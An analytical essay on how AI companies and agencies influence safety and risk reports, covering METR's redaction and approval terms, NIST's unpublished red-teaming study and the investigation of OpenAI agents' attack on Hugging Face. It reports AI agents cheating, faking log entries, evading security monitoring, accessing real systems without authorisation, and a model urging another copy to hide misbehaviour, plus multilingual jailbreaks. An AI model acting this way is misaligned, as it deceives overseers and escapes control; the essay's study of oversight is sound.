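Several states sought messages in which Meta's lawyers had urged changes to a company slide deck. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang let Meta keep the messages private but ordered it to hand over the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

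Meta has failed to overturn the District of Columbia order. Williams refused to reconsider it in January 2026 and accused the company of trying to recharacterise the messages by "sleight of hand", according to *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026). Business groups argued on appeal that her approach could expose ordinary advice about avoiding lawsuits, such as a lawyer asking an employee not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion. In July the District of Columbia Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition, as MLex reported in *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The court said it could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. The decision leaves the order in place, but because that standard is so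 hard to meet, it does not settle who was right about the messages.

Of these cases, Meta's has the strongest public evidence that lawyers intervened in research on harm from a company's own products. As in an internal safety evaluation, employees looked for dangers their employer could later have to answer for in court. But Sattizahn and his colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who used social media and headsets, and the four court documents concern research on teenagers, not tests of Meta's AI models. Much of the research was also meant for colleagues and executives, whereas developers write system cards for the public.

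### OpenAI's economists

An allegation about OpenAI concerns economic research rather than safety testing. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI could do, such as job losses. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, Wired had four sources, and at least two members of the economic research team had left over the issue.

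Tom Cunningham, a researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He then joined METR. An economist who had worked with OpenAI told Wired anonymously that the company increasingly published work that made its technology look good.

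Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company in an internal message after Cunningham left. He said that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it was more than a research institution. He wrote that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes," so it should build solutions as well as publish research. This is a reasonable argument for doing more than publishing, but it doesn't explain why a company working on a problem would need to hold back a study of it.

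The reporting line gives some support to Cunningham's complaint. Aaron Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, manages the research and reports to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Lehane is a former political adviser known for damage control. The economists might find something embarrassing, and their manager reports to an executive whose job includes defending the company's reputation. But neither Landymore nor Gizmodo identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked or a result that it changed, and neither describes lawyers as responsible.

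Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 after running its AGI Readiness team, which advised on preparing for much more capable AI. He said that so many people reviewed the company's publications, from so many angles, that it had become hard to publish on every topic important to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its economic researchers under Chatterji. Brundage was describing limits on the choice of subjects, which can keep a finding from the public even if no one alters it.

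### Google's papers and an unpublished government test

In February 2021 Reuters reported on an internal email from Nicholas Carlini, a Google scientist who studied how language models can leak text from their training data. Carlini objected that company lawyers had required changes to a draft paper, such as replacing "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks". Google replied that it had edited the paper because the draft used some legal terms inaccurately. This appears to be the nearest public case of lawyers editing research on the dangers of a language model, but it involved an academic paper about privacy, not a test that Google was relying on to decide whether a model was safe to release.

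In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a more serious but less well-supported allegation about Google DeepMind. An unnamed person said the laboratory had stopped research showing its Gemini model to be less capable or less safe than rivals' models, and had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it would look hostile. Someone close to the laboratory denied that it blocked papers about security flaws. No draft has become public, so outsiders can't tell what the research found or who made the decision. At Anthropic, the public disputes have been about what outside evaluators may publish, as in METR's redacted assessment.

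Only one of the unpublished studies described here tested AI models for harmful behaviour, and it was the US government's. In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, ran a two-day exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. About 40 researchers at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, tried to make several AI systems misbehave, including Meta's language model Llama and a tool that generates video avatars. The Decoder reports in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* that the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, users could get Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

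The organisers finished a report, but NIST never published it. Wired first reported this in August 2025, citing several people familiar with the matter who said officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult even under President Biden. One participant suspected that the reason was the new administration's opposition to diversity programmes. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, declined to comment, so the evidence for the motive comes from anonymous accounts. The administration's own AI plan called for this kind of testing in July 2025.

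The developers of the tested systems seem to have had no part in the decision, although some of their representatives attended the exercise. No source has blamed lawyers either. Still, the case shows that moving an evaluation out of a company doesn't guarantee publication, because a government agency also has superiors to please.

### Safety evaluations themselves

There appears to be no public case of lawyers altering the result of a test for dangerous abilities or misalignment in a developer's system card or risk report. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because developers control the wording of these reports and rarely publish drafts, so outsiders normally see only the final results and wording.

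David Robinson oversaw the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on 12 major launches, according to an essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*. According to Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds*, he complained that OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care and relying on optimism about solving problems as they arose. OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and would pause training or hold back models when it needed to slow down.

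Published accounts of the essay mention no altered findings. Robinson criticised his former employer harshly, so one might expect him to have mentioned tampering if he had seen it. But the essay was short and about culture, and a former employee may have legal reasons not to describe particular documents. The lack of any mention makes it somewhat less likely that OpenAI routinely and blatantly rewrote results. It is little evidence about subtler changes, such as a softer verb or a caveat moved to a later page, which a writer might accept as ordinary editing.

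Short deadlines can also keep a developer's testers from finding a problem. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of its GPT-4o model before launch.

Any employees who saw a lawyer change a result would have reasons to keep quiet. In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before taking concerns to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to prevent such disclosures, and it published a whistleblowing policy that October. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the policy's reporting channels run through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. An employee who objected to a lawyer's edit might therefore have to report it to that lawyer's own department. Most OpenAI employees could also lose valuable future payouts if the company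 dismissed them.

Researchers at Meta described some of the lawyers' advice to one another in writing. The District of Columbia later sued Meta, which handed over the messages and then tried to take them back. A judge could read about the advice because the researchers had written it down.

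## What control have AI companies had over outside evaluators' reports?

An outside evaluator can describe a company's edits in its report if the contract allows it. METR has done this since 2025, usually in a note at the top of a report or in an appendix. These notes are probably the best public evidence of what companies can do to an evaluator's text, though they give only the evaluator's account of contracts that are mostly not public.

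METR labels each evaluation as either a partnership or having no company involvement. It gave the second label to its early 2025 tests of two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A developer that shares no confidential information with METR has none to protect in the report, so it has no claim to see the draft. But METR can work this way only after a model's release, and without internal data or staff interviews. Companies have offered that access in exchange for some control over the report.

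### OpenAI's right to approve

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. A developer may know something about a model that would make the test results misleading, so METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of assumptions for the company to confirm. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, as METR mentioned in a "Note on independence". Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had redacted in a comment on the forum LessWrong: some details and the specific language of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that the redactions had not affected the conclusions or the tone.

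The checklist language is probably the biggest loss to readers. In a hypothetical case, a company might confirm that it never trained a model to hide its reasoning, or only that it never did so directly. An evaluator who relies on a company's assurances needs their exact wording, and a reader who sees only a paraphrase has to trust that it kept every qualifier.

In November 2025 METR described OpenAI's terms more fully in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the team would check for confidential information and not judge conclusions about safety, but the contract gave OpenAI the right to block risk conclusions. Both the approval requirement and this right later applied to the GPT-5.6 Sol report.

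OpenAI could have blocked a conclusion like METR's forecast in the same report. METR estimated the length of software task that OpenAI's models might complete half the time by April 2026. It extended past trends, allowed for OpenAI possibly using similarly capable models about 60 days before the public, and got a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes. It then adopted a more cautious ceiling of 20 hours, which it still considered too low for a catastrophe. METR chose the 60-day figure itself. OpenAI later gave METR confidential information on the subject, and METR wrote that this had let it reach a more confident view. If the information had pointed to a much longer lead, any warning from METR would have depended on a non-public fact, and OpenAI could have refused to let METR publish it.

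OpenAI also controlled the schedule. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 12 November OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary draft two days later.

By METR's account, OpenAI has kept to the informal understanding. It let METR (2026) publish that it had detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested in the same way. METR also disclosed that the incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A communications team concerned only with the company's image would have had reason to cut both statements. But METR also concluded in each of these reports that the model did not pose the catastrophic risks it was testing for. There is no public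 sign that OpenAI has ever had to decide whether to approve a METR report with the opposite conclusion.

### Reviews of Anthropic's own arguments

In 2025, METR assessed the reasoning in an Anthropic report that argued Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Because of a confidentiality agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) before publication. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to the review as it stood. METR described an informal understanding with Anthropic like the one it had with OpenAI.

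Anthropic also gave METR versions of Anthropic's own report with and without the planned redactions, and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were accurate and outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether any redaction was relevant to METR's disagreements with Anthropic. METR found the redactions small and clearly marked. They concerned details of training, differences between generations of models and the state of Anthropic's internal research.

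Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and METR recommended that the company at least summarise it. Readers of the final report learned that Anthropic had shared with METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used for training. The estimate itself stayed secret, and METR could not directly verify it.

METR used an assurance checklist here too, and one of Anthropic's answers turned out to be unreliable. Anthropic first reported that training had put only negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of that text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. To check the company's answers,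 METR had also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them, but it had completed only one interview by the time it published.

An earlier draft of METR's review contained 17 minor and 6 significant objections. The published review had 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. METR gave these counts in a footnote but published only the final review, so readers couldn't see the objections it had removed.

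### Publication in two versions

In 2026 METR began publishing both its original and updated reviews. On 11 February Anthropic sent it a draft risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR's updated review had two fewer significant objections and six fewer minor ones. METR (2026) recommended that readers refer to the original review, which judged the report as METR first received it.

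When a company revises its report until the reviewer drops its objections, the report improves, but the review then makes the company's unaided reasoning look stronger than it was. One objection that METR dropped concerned Anthropic's central argument about how a model might acquire dangerous goals. Anthropic had focused on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and METR objected that such goals could plausibly arise at earlier stages. The updated review mentions this objection only in an appendix of removed issues. Readers who skipped the appendix would not learn that Anthropic's draft had this gap, so they would have less idea how far to trust the company's risk arguments when no outsider has reviewed them.

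According to the appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, and METR could tell readers if it did. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR wrote that Anthropic had this power because the process was still a pilot, and that METR wanted to limit future publication reviews to redactions.

In practice METR's only change was to reword one minor objection to reveal less about how the scale and training of Opus 4.6 differed from those of Opus 4.5. METR kept its point that the differences could be large enough that good behaviour from Opus 4.5 gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

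Anthropic also let METR publish an embarrassing passage about a staff survey. The company had cited the survey, in which none of the 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that, according to Anthropic's system card, three of them had first called this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after the company followed up, and METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured them.

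METR also reviewed the reasons Anthropic gave for its five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property, but METR noted that one of those passages contained none and was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside, but it had no power to make Anthropic do so.

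Readers are less likely to notice information that a company gives a reviewer privately and leaves out of its report. METR said Anthropic should analyse why Opus 4.6 refused to help with safety research less often than earlier models, but dropped this objection after Anthropic explained the cause in private correspondence. Readers know that METR found the explanation satisfactory, but they don't know what it was. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published each piece of information it shared privately.

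The two-version format revealed more in May 2026, when METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on whether its models could automate research. METR (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on another staff survey, with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on this evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

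In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk is very low but found the evidence inadequate, and it put both findings in the executive summary. According to the review, METR again used confidential material, some of it left over from the earlier review. METR did not mention in its announcement whether Anthropic still had a veto, but if Anthropic did, it chose not to use it against an unfavourable finding.

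### Four companies in one report

In a single exercise in February and March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents plausibly could start small ones but could not make them very hard to stop.

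Four AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a near-final draft one week before planned publication. METR told them the draft was for notice, not approval, but it made minor corrections and additions after they commented.

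Under the pilot agreement, which covered only the industry-level report, the companies could redact or anonymise facts about themselves but could not approve or reject the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on its earlier agreements. But in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team again had the right to approve METR's report on the company's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the work. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell from the report whose monitoring is weakest. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An author should usually omit such claims anyway, but METR listed this among the effects of its relationships with the companies.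 Outsiders can't check whether it was equally strict about weak claims that flattered a company.

### Withdrawal without notice

METR also let any company leave the pilot silently before the company approved non-public information for the report. Because METR prepared the private reports before asking for that approval, a company could have read what METR wrote about it and then left for any reason. There is no evidence that any company did this, but a silent exit would not leave evidence.

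These terms could distort the public's view. Suppose an evaluator examines ten companies and finds reassuring results for seven and bad results for three. If two of those three withdraw, the evaluator publishes eight reports, only one of which contains bad results.

A reader would conclude that about one company in eight (12.5%) has a serious problem, when the true figure is three in ten (30%). Every published sentence could still be accurate. The evaluator could also truthfully say that none of the eight companies had redacted anything important, because the missing evidence was never in those eight reports.

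The reader would probably also misjudge the company with the published bad result, which would look like an outlier even though two others did just as badly and kept their results private. Regulators and customers might concentrate on that company, and it would have a good reason to withdraw next time. If the results were otherwise the same, the public would then see seven reports, all reassuring.

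The evaluator could undo much of the damage by publishing how many companies started. A reader who knew that ten had started and two had left could work out that between one and three of the ten had bad results, and might reasonably suspect three. This is harder with AI companies because there are so few of them that the count could help identify a company that left. If METR had announced that five companies started and four finished, journalists would have had only a few candidates for the fifth.

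METR had a sensible reason to let companies withdraw silently. It was asking them to share sensitive information in a process that nobody had tried before, and some might have refused to start if leaving would have embarrassed them. But a company that leaves after reading its private report may be leaving because of the findings, while a refusal at the start reveals little because the company doesn't yet know what the evaluator would find. An evaluator could keep most of the benefit by allowing silent withdrawal only until it shares its findings with the company.

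### The redaction summary statement

METR included a redaction summary statement near the top of the Frontier Risk Report. It wrote that, apart from what the report explicitly noted, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't see what was redacted but METR can, so the statement lets them rely on METR's judgement of whether the companies' redactions mattered.

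METR had to decide what counted as important, and it called this a subjective judgement. It disclosed that the companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims, and that it had not qualified the statement or noted these removals elsewhere. This may have been reasonable, but a detail can matter to a reader without changing an expert's conclusion. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company removed an account of an agent that copied a password and then deleted the log entry. METR already believed agents could do such things, so its conclusion would stay the same and the statement would need no qualification, but a sceptical reader might have found that account more persuasive than anything else in the report.

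A redaction summary statement covers only what a company removed, not information the company never provided, claims METR decided not to make, or companies that dropped out. An evaluator also needs permission to include one, which METR and Redwood lacked in their October 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring system. If a report has no such statement, readers can't assume that the company didn't alter it.

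### The August 2026 risk report

METR had found in earlier reviews of Anthropic's work that the hidden material made little difference to its main conclusions. This changed with the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company admitted in the public version that its monitoring did not cover all use of AI agents and could be disabled in simple ways. It described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed the report. Future models learn from text on the web, so a published list of gaps could teach them to avoid monitoring.

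On 20 October METR published its review of the report's section on misalignment. The examples Anthropic had withheld led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

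Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the details, and it disclosed that the gaps existed. Readers of the public report could still underestimate how serious the gaps were. METR could correct that impression without revealing the examples, because it was free to say that the examples had lowered its opinion of the monitoring.

On 5 November, METR published two more documents, including a review of the risk report's section on automated research. METR had read the public and private versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions in August had therefore made the company's risks look smaller in two sections. This doesn't prove that Anthropic made the redactions for that purpose, since specific weaknesses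 and internal measures of progress are also the details a company has most reason to protect.

The other document was METR's own heavily redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They used internal test scores, data on computing power and about 15 staff interviews, and submitted a full report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In a few cases Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive.

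Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026) includes a two-paragraph statement summarizing the redactions. METR wrote there that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret information. It supplied a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

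METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It also reported no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months. METR said its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it was not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have only the conclusion and can't judge whether METR's latest change of mind was justified.

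thezvi took the redactions to imply that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. METR's own statement doesn't support this much. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. It also wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question.

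Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), while acknowledging that they made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and would have wanted to hide the same evidence from competitors even if safety had not been a concern.

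Two months after Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, the company let METR publish an uncomfortable estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before. This is some of the best evidence that a company can tolerate bad news from an evaluator, but it is limited because the estimate may also appeal to investors.

The table lists the terms that METR described in seven of its reports.

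| Date | Subject | What the company could do | What METR removed or changed | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Review the report before publication | Checklist details and wording, some reasoning extracts, context on an interim report | A note on independence; a staff member listed the redactions later |
| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | Review the text under a confidentiality agreement | Nothing | That Anthropic had reviewed the text and made no modifications |
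| November 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Approve the report; block risk conclusions based on non-public information | Nothing in the conclusions or tone | The approval requirement and the right to block |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Redact sensitive information; veto the review | Wording of one minor objection | The veto, the change and both versions of the review |
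| May 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Redact non-public facts; withdraw silently; comment during one week's notice | Some supporting details and some unflattering claims | A redaction summary statement and an account of its limits |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Approve the report; block risk conclusions based on non-public information | Nothing in the conclusions or tone | The approval requirement and the right to block |
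| November 2026 | Research speed at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | A long redaction summary statement and a table of the evidence |

### The investigation of the Claude incidents

Companies have also invited METR to investigate incidents. METR staff took part in the outside investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Anthropic (2026) then announced a similar agreement in September, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in four incidents during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup left the models connected.

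Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to prepare for the investigation, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also revised its own explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September it thought that Claude had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and had acted recklessly. Anthropic said its first analysis was weak because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. A company's early account of an incident can therefore be too favourable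 even when nobody has removed a finding.

Anthropic's agreement with METR gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information with it. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could continue if both sides agreed, and Anthropic promised METR as much time as it considered necessary. When Anthropic announced these terms, it did not say who could redact or approve METR's findings.

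No results from the investigation seem to have been public by early November. METR's updates up to 5 November included no report on the incidents, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* described the investigation as separate from METR's report on research speed.

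## How was the report on the Hugging Face incident drafted, edited and redacted?

About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were responsible.

The outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, added an appendix to their report that gives the dates of their visits to OpenAI, the drafts they submitted and the company's replies. The public rarely sees this kind of exchange between an evaluator and a company.

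### The terms of 29 July

OpenAI and the investigators agreed terms on 29 July, one day after METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. METR wanted investigators to be able to search a model's training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. For a deeper inquiry, it suggested removing parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changed, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

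The agreement was much narrower and limited the investigators to seven questions. Six of them closely resembled questions in METR's proposal: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together.

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair. The test's makers, who do not work for OpenAI, estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be hacked in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat. It was also the question most likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI.

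The agreement left out three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators would also not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach had spread.

OpenAI said it started the period on 26 June because a model had then gained administrator access to an important internal system for the first time. The agreement did not let the investigators check whether this was the first time, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. The end date, 13 July, is better supported, because Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access that day and the transcripts are consistent with this.

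OpenAI staff described the events outside those dates at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. They said agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and that the break-in to OpenAI's own systems had continued after 13 July. But the public has only OpenAI's account of those events, because the investigators had agreed not to examine them.

Under the publication terms, the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Wijk and colleagues don't mention OpenAI having a right to block conclusions about risk, as it had with METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report in June. But almost everything the investigators learned at OpenAI was non-public, so the company could probably have redacted most of their findings.

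The investigators and OpenAI also negotiated the wording of the notes that mark where material was removed. If they had not agreed on a note about something important, the investigators could still have disclosed the gap in the redaction summary statement on the first page. They wrote there that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### Six drafts in three weeks

The investigators submitted six drafts between 1 and 21 August. OpenAI replied four times, and three of those replies included redactions.

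| Dates | The investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | Make the first visit and start writing | Supplies about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more |
| 1–2 August | Submit a first draft, then a significantly revised one | Gives feedback between the two drafts |
| 3 August | Offer a proposal for fuller data | Chooses to continue with the existing data |
| 5–7 August | Make the second visit and submit a third draft | Answers questions about how it assembled the data |
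| 12–14 August | Submit a fourth draft and a new data proposal | Sends feedback and redactions, then agrees to supply most of the data |
| 15–16 August | Make the third visit | Supplies about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had |
| 19–20 August | Submit a fifth draft | Sends feedback and redactions |
| 21–24 August | Submit a sixth draft | Sends redactions and final edits |
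| 26 August | Publish their report | Publishes its own report |

The investigators wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises, and on 1 August OpenAI sent the file to their accounts, where they finished it. They warned in this draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. They did not know how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts or how many were missing, and the full record of the agents' messages had reached them late on the last day.

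On 3 August they asked OpenAI for a wider set of data but said they were happy to continue without it, as long as they could describe clearly what was missing. OpenAI took that option because, it said, collecting everything would take substantially longer.

During the second visit, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random to measure how much was missing from their transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only 3 of those to agents in the transcripts, so their third draft warned of gaps.

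OpenAI checked this result with a more thorough search and traced 6 of the 15 messages. It then sampled 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of those. After allowing for messages its search had missed, OpenAI estimated coverage at roughly 30% and invited the investigators back to work with a more complete set.

After seeing the limitations noted in a draft, OpenAI supplied the missing data, and Wijk and colleagues write that it did so to address those limitations. This is the best evidence in the episode that showing a company a draft can improve a report. Sharing the draft helped partly because the investigators had insisted on describing the gaps in the data.

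The selection of the new transcripts also depended less on OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI had chosen the earlier ones by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of particular vulnerabilities. It chose this last set with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board, similar to a search the investigators had proposed. The investigators then picked another 100 random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. They believed that agents in their transcripts had also written six of the other seven.

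With the fuller data, the investigators corrected at least one serious misreading. They had thought that a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was usually the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others. They also discovered the faked entries, which appeared in at least 96 transcripts and which an earlier search for deception had missed.

But they had only two days with the fuller data. They ran twelve AI searches, each for a particular kind of behaviour, and did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them. One of those three covered agents' attempts to get around automated security and monitoring, so they took their examples on that subject from the smaller set. After 16 August they wrote away from OpenAI's premises, and some footnotes concern details they could no longer check, such as which agent had given another an order.

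The investigators also relied on OpenAI for the analysis. They could not have read the roughly 1,300 transcripts in that time, because most were extremely long, so they used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free usage, switched off the safety filters that had been blocking the work, and raised the processing limit tenfold by the third visit.

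About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct had been malicious and deceptive. According to Kahn's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Greenblatt later wrote that the AI analysis was often wrong or missing key details.

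The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. Their report could therefore be too favorable to the agents even if nobody at OpenAI had changed the text.

### What OpenAI removed

The largest known redaction was of verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100, but OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators chose the ones they considered most important. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, adding angle brackets where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

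Limiting the number of quotations is a strange way to protect a secret, because OpenAI could have removed only the excerpts that revealed how it trains its models. OpenAI may have worried that rivals could learn more from 100 excerpts than from 30, even if no single excerpt revealed much. The public explanation is too brief to show whether this was its concern.

Even when a paraphrase is accurate, readers can't see how the agent wrote or check the investigators' interpretation against the original. In several places, for example, the investigators replaced an agent's exclamation with "[Excitement]". They also omitted one passage altogether, in which an agent considered whether faked entries could fool the test's scoring system. They were too unsure of the passage's meaning to paraphrase it.

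OpenAI also removed the exact lengths of the transcripts and the size of each agent's budget, which limited how much the agent could reason before it had to stop. OpenAI had part of one agent's name replaced with "[big]", probably because the name included the size of its budget.

The budgets would have been useful to other developers. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's own investigation found that the agents behaved worst when they had a potentially impossible task and a lot of time and reasoning to use on it. A developer that wants to avoid a similar incident might want to know how much is too much, but neither the investigators nor Forlini gives a figure. Rivals could also use the numbers to learn how OpenAI runs its research, so the company had a plausible reason to hide them.

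The most important missing facts may be about the unreleased model that powered about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told the investigators that this was a research model not intended for production, and removed some of their text about how the company trained and used it. The first of the seven questions was what kind of models had taken part, so this redaction affects an answer that the investigators had agreed to give. Without this information, readers can't easily judge whether OpenAI's other models might behave the same way.

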